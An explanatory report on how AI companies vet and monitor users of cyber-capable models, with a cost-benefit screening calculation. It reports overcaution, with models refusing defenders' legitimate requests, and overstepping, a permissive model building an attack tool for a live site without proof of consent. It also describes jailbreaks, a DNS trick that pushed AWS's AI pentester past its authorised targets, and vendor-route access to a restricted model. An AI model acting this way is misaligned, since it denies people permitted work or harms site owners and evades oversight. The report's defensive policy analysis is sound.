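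A portable digital credential could remove the need to repeat these checks. The issuer, perhaps a government or an examination body, signs a digital statement about a person, who keeps it in a phone app. Any company they show it to can check the signature against the issuer's public key without contacting the issuer. Mobile driving licences already work roughly like this. Some credentials also allow selective disclosure, in which the holder reveals one fact and hides the rest. For example, OpenAI could confirm that an applicant is over 18 without learning her address or date of birth, and Anthropic could confirm that she holds a current testing certificate without keeping a copy of her passport.

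A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. An applicant could use one to prove that one of several approved bodies had certified her, without revealing her name, her certificate number or which body it was. This would suit bug hunters who work under pseudonyms.

Full anonymity would remove the main benefit of an identity check, which is keeping banned people out. Cryptographers can partly solve this by including in the proof a code computed from the applicant's credential and the company's name. The same person would always have the same code at Anthropic, so Anthropic could recognise someone it had banned. She would have a different code at OpenAI, so the two companies could not match their records of her. If she used the model in a crime, investigators would have only a code unless the credential's issuer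 could identify her under a court order.

Such a credential would have let users prove only their citizenship when the June export controls barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. It would also make these bans easier for governments to impose.

None of the three companies offers portable credentials or zero-knowledge proofs as a way to get access to its programme, and Anthropic explicitly rejects mobile driving licences. The closest equivalent in use is the signed statement a security key sends to OpenAI, which proves the make of the device but contains no information about its owner. Companies have practical reasons to be cautious, because criminals who stole or rented a widely accepted credential could use it at several companies at once, unless it were tied to a physical key, as OpenAI's accounts now are.

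No independent body approves researchers for restricted models on behalf of several companies. Anthropic accepts CREST accreditations and CVE credits as evidence, but it makes the decision itself. The intermediaries suggested in the 2024 safe-harbour paper and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse are still only proposals, and both are for people who test AI models, not defenders who want a model to write exploits.

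Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to serve many users without vetting them. Anthropic reasoned that the greatest risk comes from letting people prompt the model directly, so it began to run Mythos behind its code-scanning product, Claude Security. Enterprise customers receive a list of vulnerabilities in code they own and suggested patches, but they can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic planned to let its partners build similar products. Defenders with code to protect can already use Claude Security, which requires less of them than the verification programme does, but it can't help bug hunters, who need the exploit itself.

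People who do need direct access could apply once to a shared vetting body, which would have no product to protect. Its mistakes would be more serious, though, since a wrongful refusal could shut a researcher out of every company's models at once. The bigger obstacle is probably that companies fear being blamed for what their users do. When Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws in June, the government acted against Anthropic, and a company that expects the same will want the final say over its users. Universities may be willing to answer for misuse, as the 2024 proposal asked, when they vouch for researchers who probe a chatbot's answers, but they would risk much more by vouching for someone who wants help writing exploits.

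## Checking that the work is authorised

A company that expects to be blamed for its users' actions needs to check who they are and whether their work is authorised. Authorisation depends on the job, so an identity check can't establish it. A penetration tester with a genuine passport and a respected certificate may be breaking the law if she attacks a server she doesn't have permission to test. Her permission can also end when her contract expires, and checking her identity again wouldn't detect that.

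To confirm that a test is authorised, the company would need to know who owns the target, whether the owner has agreed to the test, which systems and methods the agreement covers, and when it begins and ends. OpenAI requires approved users to accept a policy that forbids malicious use and also dual-use work "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", so an honest tester who exceeds the scope of her contract also breaks the rules.

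Asking the user can't establish that work is authorised, because the model has only the user's answers to go on. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a test in which language models devised their own procedure for recognising their developer and then judged the user's answers, with no outside record to compare them against. One model, Qwen, welcomed the user back and offered to help with the codebase, though at least one of the models still refused requests for API keys and other secrets. A tester who types "the owner has agreed" gives a model no better evidence than that user did, so the check has to happen outside the model.

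### A test for a client

A furniture retailer hires the penetration tester's five-person firm to attack its web application from 7 to 18 December. The contract covers the shop's website and customer portal. It excludes the payment page, which an outside payment company runs, and forbids anything that might take the shop offline. The tester wants an AI model to help her write an exploit for the portal's login.

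At Anthropic, a security testing firm needs Red Team Access. The closest thing to a test agreement in its application may be a redacted contract, which a small firm without accreditation can submit, but that contract covers a past job and the firm can black out the client's name. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that each test is approved in advance, but it lists no such confirmation for testing firms, even though they attack other organisations' systems. Those firms are still bound by the programme's terms and the usage policy.

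Red Team Access alone covers only internal use, which Anthropic defines as security work on the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. To work for the retailer, the firm must register a managed service, in which its staff operate Claude and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. The firm explains how the service runs and who operates the model, and a named company officer signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. It approves each service rather than each client, and the information it asks for does not include client names, so it could approve the firm's penetration testing without knowing that the retailer is a client.

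Anthropic does not apply the authorisation check to bug bounty hunters, because it counts independent research within a bounty programme's rules as internal use, even though the target belongs to someone else.

OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to this job. An approved user may test systems that belong to others with explicit permission, which the tester has. But OpenAI also restricts approved accounts to internal security work, which it defines as excluding "externally offered security services", and her firm sells those services. The firm would have to join the *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, in which trained staff operate the model and customers receive the results. Partners can get Daybreak Red for penetration testing, according to Cyber Daily. OpenAI contacts applicants whose plans it considers a good fit and doesn't promise anyone a place.

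The table sets out how the two companies' published rules deal with each thing they would need to know about the retailer's test.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the firm a real testing business? | Evidence: business check and proof of professional work | Evidence: business check and eligibility review |
| May it work for clients? | The firm's own description of its service, with an officer's sign-off | OpenAI's judgement of the firm's partner application |
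| Does the retailer own the application? | No check | No check |
| Has the retailer agreed to the test? | The firm's word, in accepting rules that require permission | The firm's word, in accepting rules that require permission |
| Does a request stay within the contract? | No check | No check by OpenAI, though the firm can set limits for its own agents |
| Has the contract expired? | No check | No check |

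A firm's own statement that its work is authorised has some value. OpenAI lists legal attestations among its access controls, and a firm that makes a false one could lose its account and be sued. But the firm faces those penalties only if the AI company discovers that the attestation was false.

On 8 December the tester gives Claude the portal's address and asks for a script that skips the login check. Her account's filters now allow exploit development, and their settings would be the same if she had entered a competitor's address. Two days later, her script follows a link from the shop's basket to the payment company's server, which the contract does not cover. On 21 December she runs the script again to check the retailer's fix, forgetting that the test ended three days earlier. She means no harm in either case. Anthropic has never seen the contract, so it could not tell that she had gone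 beyond what it allowed.

### Controls on approved accounts

To contain the risk, both companies limit where and how an approved customer can use the extra permissions. In Anthropic's developer console, an administrator assigns the programme to particular workspaces, but can't assign it to the default one. OpenAI has a similar rule for projects in its API, and only an owner of the whole organisation, not a project owner, can switch the access on. If a testing firm also runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude in another workspace, the chatbot keeps the ordinary filters. Anthropic's Team plans don't allow this separation because access applies to every user, so Anthropic tells Team customers not to serve their own clients from an approved account until Anthropic has cleared the service.

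At OpenAI, an administrator must first enable reduced refusals for a role or project. In Codex, the user must then switch on Daybreak before making a request. In the API, a request to GPT-6.1 Terra that leaves out the Daybreak setting gets the standard safeguards. A developer working on the company website therefore keeps the standard safeguards unless they turn Daybreak on. Anthropic's individual plans have no such switch, and access turns on automatically after approval.

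Anthropic's two higher tiers cap the number of users. The administrator must also turn off API keys altogether before the console will activate a workspace in these tiers, so programs have to use temporary credentials. OpenAI requires approved network addresses by default for GPT-6 Cyber, but its *IP allowlist* explains that these restrict only API requests, not people who sign in to the platform with a browser.

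These controls all concern the person or program making the request. An approved address list shows that the request came from the testing firm's office, but not whether the resulting attack targets the retailer or a stranger. Anthropic's requirement that Red Team customers control outbound network traffic comes closer to restricting the target. The firm could set its test machines to reach only the retailer's website and portal, which would have stopped the script at the payment page. But the firm chooses the addresses, and Anthropic relies on the firm's assurance that the controls exist.

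Both companies forbid customers from passing on their access. OpenAI bans resale, proxying (relaying other people's requests through an approved account) and building the access into products for outsiders, except through its partner programme. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without approval. It accepts some defensive products built on the lowest tier if customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers, but it doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Without these rules, one verified firm could give hundreds of unverified people access.

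OpenAI also offers a check on individual actions through a Codex feature called auto-review. It examines any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent carries it out, and can block one that poses a significant risk of destruction. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use auto-review but doesn't require it. It also recommends stating which systems and actions are authorised and enforcing those limits through permission profiles. The testing firm could write a profile for the retailer's job that would stop the agent from reaching the payment page. But because the firm writes its own profile, this protects against an agent's mistakes and wouldn't stop a dishonest tester.

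OpenAI also advises running security work in isolation, without access to the open internet or sensitive production systems. This suits research on a copy of a program, but not a test of a live shop unless the retailer supplies a copy of its site. OpenAI's *Codex Security plugin* tells users to scan only code that they own or that their organisation authorises them to assess, but users decide whether to comply.

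### Monitoring and client secrets

Monitoring could catch some of what the entry checks miss. A single request for a login bypass is normal for a penetration tester, but forty such requests in one night, each for a different company's site, would be suspicious. The AI provider can see that pattern only if it keeps the requests long enough to compare them.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes two kinds of attack that emerge only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns spread their work over many small tasks. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for most customers who previously had zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as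 Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

No Anthropic employee can read the stored data by default. A small group of approved reviewers may do so in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a log that they can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

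A firm testing a retailer's security has reason to worry about a 30-day log of its conversations with Claude. Those conversations may contain the retailer's source code, a list of unfixed flaws and a working exploit, and perhaps passwords or customer records that the tester came across. Testing contracts usually require the firm to keep all of this confidential, but the log puts a copy in the hands of a company the retailer has never dealt with. Large companies raised a similar objection when they told Anthropic that adding a data supplier meant notifying their customers and changing their contracts. The testing firm may have to ask each client for consent.

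Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires participants to accept data retention, unless they are organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Those organisations can join with zero data retention, but only for internal use. The published exemption therefore covers a firm testing its own systems but not work for clients, which involves the clients' secrets.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Business customers can apply for zero data retention, but approval for Daybreak doesn't include it. OpenAI may also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep any content its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

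Both companies have since designed systems that look for patterns across many requests without showing the content to their own staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the first, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. The customer's prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related requests together, and when they find a risk they send OpenAI a short signal with the risk's category and severity. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. It can choose to share the relevant content if it wants to appeal.

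OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the data on its own machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In August the company was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin rolling it out more widely in September. By late November its developer documentation listed Private Safety Processing as an option for zero-retention customers, who must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. API projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention now generally have to use it.

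Anthropic announced its equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. A customer can keep its activity data in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop attack tools or the use of stolen credentials. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the flags go straight to the customer, whose staff review them, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

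More than 100 customers, including large US banks, helped design the new system. Anthropic began a phased rollout and aimed for broad availability in the autumn, but as of 2 December it still described general availability as still to come. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the sign-up page, warns that applying doesn't guarantee access. The delay matters for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support the human review of flags that the Cyber Verification Program requires by default. Unless they have a retention exemption, these customers can't join the programme until the new system arrives.

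Sending the flags to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose password has been stolen or whose agent has started deleting files. But a firm that attacks people without permission would receive the reports of its own misconduct, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores the flags. Even an honest small firm may struggle. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. At a firm with five people, the reviewer could easily be the tester who set off the alert.

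OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer better, because OpenAI receives a signal and can close the account. But the signal contains only a category and a severity. Penetration testers routinely write exploits, so an alert about exploit development doesn't show whether the target agreed to be tested. To clear herself, a tester may have to show OpenAI the content, including the client secrets that the system was meant to protect.

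Reading the whole conversation wouldn't settle whether the test was authorised either. An Anthropic reviewer would see which site the tester attacked, but would see the contract only if she had pasted it in, and a criminal could paste in a forged one. OpenAI's support process has the same problem. In August, OpenAI asked users who reported a blocked request to state whether they owned the system or had permission to test it. It also told them, as it still does, not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless it specifically asked for them. Its staff would therefore know that the tester claimed to have permission, but not which company she meant.

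### Permission that software can check

One kind of proof already in use with AI models has a website's owner show control over its address. The testing service generates a random token, and the owner either adds it to the domain's entry in the DNS, the public directory that links web addresses to servers, or places it on the website itself. The service then checks for the token, which a stranger couldn't have put there.

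AWS, Amazon's cloud division, requires proof of domain ownership for every target before its AI penetration tester, AWS Security Agent, will attack a public website. Ordinary security scanners use this check too. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* treats a successful check as showing that the customer both owns the domain and may run security tests on it.

This would be easy for the furniture retailer. The tester would send the token to whoever manages the shop's domain, and if it then appeared in the directory, that would show that someone in control of the domain had cooperated. That is much better evidence than her word. But the token would not show whether whoever added it had the authority to approve an attack, and it would set no limits on methods and no end date.

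The proof can also cover too much. At AWS, verifying a domain automatically covers its subdomains, so a check on example.com also allows tests of billing.example.com. Companies often point a subdomain at a supplier's servers. If the retailer's payment page were on such a subdomain, the check would allow tests of the one system that the contract excludes.

Attackers may also get around the check. The researcher Richard Fan bypassed AWS's verification by manipulating DNS records, and AWS's AI penetration-testing agent then targeted websites he didn't control. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) advises organisations to enforce scope and authorisation outside the model and to treat such agents as highly privileged accounts.

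Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a domain check among its requirements for approved security users. Anthropic does use a similar technique to decide which cloud account receives a restricted Claude model. A customer who wants access through a cloud provider has to prove control of the account by running a command or completing a similar setup step. In principle, Anthropic could use the same proof to establish that an in-house team owns the servers it wants to attack, although the cloud provider's own rules on testing would still apply.

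Domain checks wouldn't work for bug bounty hunters, because they don't control the target's domain and its owner won't add a token for every stranger. The natural proof for them is the bounty programme's published scope, which lists the systems that outsiders may test. A tool could compare a target's address with that list before an agent attacked it. Software can evidently collect some programme terms already, as pwnkit's audit of HackerOne programmes did. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes such a comparison in its rules.

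A published scope would also leave out the many limits that programmes state in ordinary prose, such as a ban on automated scanning or a request to use test accounts only. The owner can remove a system from the list overnight, so a tool would have to check the list again before every test. Some programmes are open only to invited hunters, and the list doesn't show who was invited.

The retailer could sign a digital test agreement that names the testing firm, the permitted addresses, the forbidden methods and the dates. Software would verify the signature with the retailer's public key, then compare each action with the terms. The signature proves only that the holder of a certain key signed the agreement, so the software would also need evidence, perhaps from a domain check, that the key belongs to the site's owner.

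Researchers have proposed technical mechanisms for such agreements but have not yet connected them to any company's access programme. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a proof of concept that ties a permission to one agent, one specific request, the circumstances in which the agent acts and the policy that applies. Among other things, it aims to prevent replay, the reuse of an old permission for a new action. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can keep some details of the permission private. If the approach works at scale, it could ease the conflict over confidentiality, because the tester could prove that a valid contract covers her request without giving Anthropic the contract. Any software that blocks forbidden targets would still need to know which targets the contract allows.

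*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes deriving an agent's authority from an approval for a specific task. The approval sets the permitted action, resources and time, along with any obligations, and the agent receives an identity with no broader powers. For the retailer's test, that identity would work on two addresses until 18 December. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, permission instead belongs to the account and lasts from one job to the next.

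Companies could adopt part of this idea without cryptography. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggested granting access only until a defender has finished a specific task, such as finding and patching flaws in one software component, and letting an independent body run the process. A testing firm might dislike applying for every contract, and Anthropic could hardly handle the applications manually, since its Red Team reviews already take longer than two weeks. A signed agreement that software can read would make the idea more practical because approval could take seconds.

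Even a good authorisation document needs something to enforce it at the moment of attack. AWS can do this because its own agent sends the traffic, so the service can refuse to contact an address that the customer hasn't verified. A chatbot that writes a script can't control where the script is run. The tester can tell Claude that the script is for the retailer's portal, show a valid agreement, and then run the script from her laptop against any site with the same flaw. Signed permissions would therefore work best for agents that act through a provider's own systems. Once exploit code leaves those systems, the provider would still depend on the tester's honesty.

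## How much misuse each route lets through

An exception that anyone can claim lets in all attackers, while a check on applicants stops most of them but also turns away honest researchers who can't meet its requirements. A simple calculation shows how large these harms might be and which matter most.

### A screening calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people want a model with fewer cyber restrictions, and 100 of them plan to use it to attack someone. If the company loosens its filters for anyone who claims to be acting in good faith, all 100 attackers get access.

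Suppose instead that the company runs a check that passes 80% of honest applicants and 2% of malicious ones. It admits 7,920 honest people and 2 attackers, and turns away 1,980 honest people and 98 attackers. The odds that an admitted user is malicious follow from a standard formula:

odds after the check = odds before the check × (share of attackers who pass ÷ share of honest people who pass)

In this example, 100 applicants are malicious and 9,900 are legitimate, so the odds that an applicant is malicious are 1 to 99. The verification check passes 2% of malicious applicants and 80% of legitimate ones, which divides the odds by 40, to 1 to 3,960 among those who pass. A policy exception passes everybody, so the odds stay at 1 to 99.

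The formula doesn't count the honest applicants a check rejects. A much stricter check that passed 20% of honest applicants and 0.5% of malicious ones would give the same odds, but it would reject 7,920 honest applicants instead of 1,980.

Criminals can also steal accounts after the company has approved them. If they steal one in a thousand of the 7,922 approved accounts and sell each to an attacker whom the check rejected, about 8 more attackers gain access, bringing the total to 10. With these numbers, a company would gain more from protecting approved accounts, for instance by requiring hardware keys, than from examining passports more closely.

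The check keeps out 90 more attackers and 1,980 more honest researchers than the exception does, or 22 researchers for every attacker. Assuming all attackers do equal harm with the model and all honest researchers do equal good, the check is the better choice only if one attacker does more than 22 times as much harm as one researcher does good. The table shows how changing one assumption affects this break-even ratio.

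| Assumption changed | Attackers who pass the check | Attackers with stolen accounts | Attackers kept out | Honest people turned away | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 90 | 1,980 | 22 |
| Check passes 20% of attackers | 20 | 8 | 72 | 1,980 | 27 |
| Thieves take 1 account in 100 | 2 | 79 | 19 | 1,980 | 105 |
| Only 10 applicants are malicious | 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 1,998 | 1,100 |
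| Looser check passes 95% of honest people and 10% of attackers | 10 | 9 | 81 | 495 | 6 |

Letting through ten times as many attackers barely changes the ratio, but account theft changes it a great deal. If thieves stole one account in 81, they could supply all 98 rejected attackers, and the check's only effect would be to turn away honest people. The check also does badly when attackers are rare, because it inconveniences about 2,000 people to stop two.

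The looser check has the clearest advantage over the exception. It admits about 9 more attackers than the original check and 1,485 more honest researchers, or roughly 156 researchers for each extra attacker. The company should prefer the looser check for work where one attacker can't do 156 times as much harm as a researcher does good. This is a reason to have tiers, with an easy check for malware analysis and a hard one for exploit development.

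The calculation assumes one attempt per attacker, but Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If it judged each application independently, an attacker with a 2% chance of approval each time would have an 18% chance of being approved within ten attempts and 65% within a year of weekly attempts. Identity checks prevent this if reviewers can recognise returning applicants.

The assumption that all attackers are equally harmful is probably the least realistic. A state-backed group can register a company, hire certified testers and wait a year, while an amateur with a stolen passport photo can't. The few attackers who pass the check may therefore be the most dangerous, so keeping out 98% of attackers could prevent much less than 98% of the harm.

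### Low-risk work

An exception is clearly better when the protected act can do little harm. The best example is a safe harbour for people who report a model's flaws. An attacker who falsely claims this protection gains no new ability, and the company can still sue anyone who uses a jailbreak to break into a shop's server. If an impostor does about as much harm as an honest tester does good, the ratio of harm to benefit is about 1, far below every break-even figure in the table.

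A promise not to close testers' accounts lets through somewhat more misuse, because a ban is one of the few ways to interrupt an attacker who is searching for a jailbreak. The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour included vetting for this protection, which is consistent with the added risk.

Searching for flaws in one's own code is harder to classify, because attackers can search open-source code in the same way. A company might still let everyone search for flaws but require verification for developing exploits, roughly as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1.

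Exploit development for live targets is at the other extreme. One successful attack on a hospital could easily do thousands of times more harm than an average researcher does good in a month of testing. Checking applicants is better for this work unless almost none of them are malicious or many stolen accounts are for sale.

The harm from a stolen account also depends on its tier. In May, OpenAI published examples of how its models responded to the same requests at different access levels. When asked for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, the public GPT-5.5 was blocked or offered a harmless alternative, while the version for approved defenders wrote the exploit. The approved version declined a follow-up request to try it on a specific live website and offered to help check systems the user owned. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, built a tool to attack the live site,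 although the request gave no evidence that the site's owner had agreed. A thief would therefore have gained much less from an ordinary approved account than from a GPT-5.5-Cyber account.

### Known bypasses and unauthorised access

Rejected attackers could jailbreak the public model instead of using a stolen account. The Decoder reported that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, and that a configuration problem stopped them from verifying the final fix. Most attackers would need longer than these experts. But one expert can share a jailbreak with many others, so the best attacker's skill may matter more than the average attacker's.

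Safeguards have become harder to defeat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some types of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can make many requests, so more than 8.5% of attackers might eventually succeed against GPT-6 Astra.

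OpenAI has also begun to vary the model's refusals by account. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes training that lets the company make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Trusted-access programmes instead loosen refusals for approved users. Restricting flagged users could reduce misuse without requiring honest users to apply for access, but OpenAI may also flag honest exploit developers.

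The clearest known case of unauthorised access involved Claude Mythos Preview, an invitation-only model. Fortune reported that a group used it without permission in April, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, but had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, says Project Glasswing restricted the model to secure partner and vendor environments, but the group got in through a vendor.

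Checking applicants couldn't have stopped this group, because its members never applied. The calculation should count them among the thieves, whose number grows with every contractor and cloud service that handles the model. A short list of partners leaves fewer accounts to steal but doesn't remove the risk of theft.

These cases and the market in stolen sessions that Okta described don't show what share of approved accounts attackers control. Companies may not detect misuse, and they don't have to publish what they find. One unauthorised group among roughly 50 invited organisations isn't enough to establish a rate, especially since the group got in through a supplier. The known cases show that the theft column in the table shouldn't be zero, but they are too few to estimate the figures.

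### What the strongest models can do

The harm a single attacker could do has probably risen sharply in 2026. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built as its hardest test of hacking ability. AISI spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

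The Zero Energy test network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it has no deliberate route to the goal. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models did their own security research and built or repaired tools when they met obstacles, which AISI had not seen in earlier tests.

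GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault ended a twelfth early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

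These results came from models with their safeguards off. The public gets both Astra models with safeguards on, but businesses approved for Daybreak Red can have those safeguards relaxed. The test therefore shows roughly what a criminal could do with a stolen Red account or a jailbroken public model, although OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks some of their requests.

The test made the attack easier than a real one in several ways. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real attacker would need to get inside a company and evade its security team. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. Zero Energy also lacked the cloud services that most companies depend on. However, AISI thought the models could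 probably do more than it had measured, and it did not test what they could do with a skilled human in charge.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

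The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models affects the screening calculation more than the caveats do. An attacker with access to GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed on Zero Energy, while one with unrestricted GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded every time for less than the price of a cheap phone. A break-even ratio of 22 might have been hard to reach with a model that mostly helps people write scripts, but it looks easy to reach with one that can take over a network overnight.

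### What attackers can get elsewhere

A check on a restricted model prevents only the harm that an attacker couldn't have done by other means. The most important alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without approval. Its developer can't monitor users, close accounts or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its trained refusals.

Attackers and honest researchers can both turn to an open-weight model when a check keeps them out, so such a model reduces both the harm the check prevents and the good it blocks. Suppose each attacker does 100 units of harm with the restricted model, and each honest researcher does 2 units of good. A check that keeps out 90 attackers and 1,980 researchers prevents 9,000 units of harm and blocks 3,960 units of good. If an open-weight model lets both groups do 80% as much, the same check prevents only 1,800 units of harm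 and blocks 792 units of good. The check is still worthwhile, but its net benefit falls from 5,040 units to 1,008, a fifth of what it was.

If researchers can't use the open model, however, they lose the full 3,960 and the check does more harm than good. Some employers forbid Chinese models, and freelancers may lack the hardware to run large ones. Employers' bans don't restrict criminals. The case for a check therefore depends partly on how easily each group can switch to open models, as well as on how good those models are.

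AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones at cyber tasks by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gave the simulated attacks less weight because that test had fewer scenarios.

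The research group Epoch AI later placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

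The lag between open and closed models matters more when models improve quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that pace, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open one can. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, so the difference may be larger.

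Alternatives to restricted models are cheap. One long AISI test run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's refusals hardly slowed the testers. The evaluation company Vals found a small performance gap in simulated break-ins. GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on a WIRED article. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's. GPT-6 Sol met 27 of that scenario's 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21.

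GPT-6 Sol is an imperfect guide to what the strictest checks protect, because it belongs to Daybreak's lower tier and is older than GPT-6.2 Astra. The Vals result suggests that an attacker whom OpenAI rejects for Daybreak Blue loses fairly little, but it doesn't show that an open model could break into Zero Energy. In July, British and American government testers had found that the open-weight Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the latest closed models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

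The gap also depends on what developers of open models choose to release. In October Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's cyber test, against 90.5% for a version without the change, though it still beat its predecessor. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* also reports that a week earlier China had proposed export controls that would restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If other developers did the same as Moonshot, checks on closed models would prevent more misuse. But attackers need only one strong open model, so a single developer that declined could undo most of the effect.

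### Whether the delay is worth it

Critics say that checks mostly hinder defenders. In August Axios reported that the leading companies' models often refuse defenders' requests, while attackers can use a jailbreak, a stolen account or an open model instead. Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, began testing open-weight models partly because it could no longer rely on closed ones. It objected most to hidden guardrails, which make a model worse at security work without the user's knowledge. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini wrote in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that when Fable 5 blocks a request, the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

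The critics' best example is Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to read its attack logs. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, head of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

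Papadatos's point supports the other reading, that even a short delay is valuable because defenders need it more than attackers do. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra in 2027, since AISI's work suggests that open models trail closed ones by four to six months. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

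Defenders' head start can be shorter than planned even among closed models. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within weeks of the Mythos launch, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the advantage promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. But OpenAI had its own safeguards, so this didn't make the ability available to everyone.

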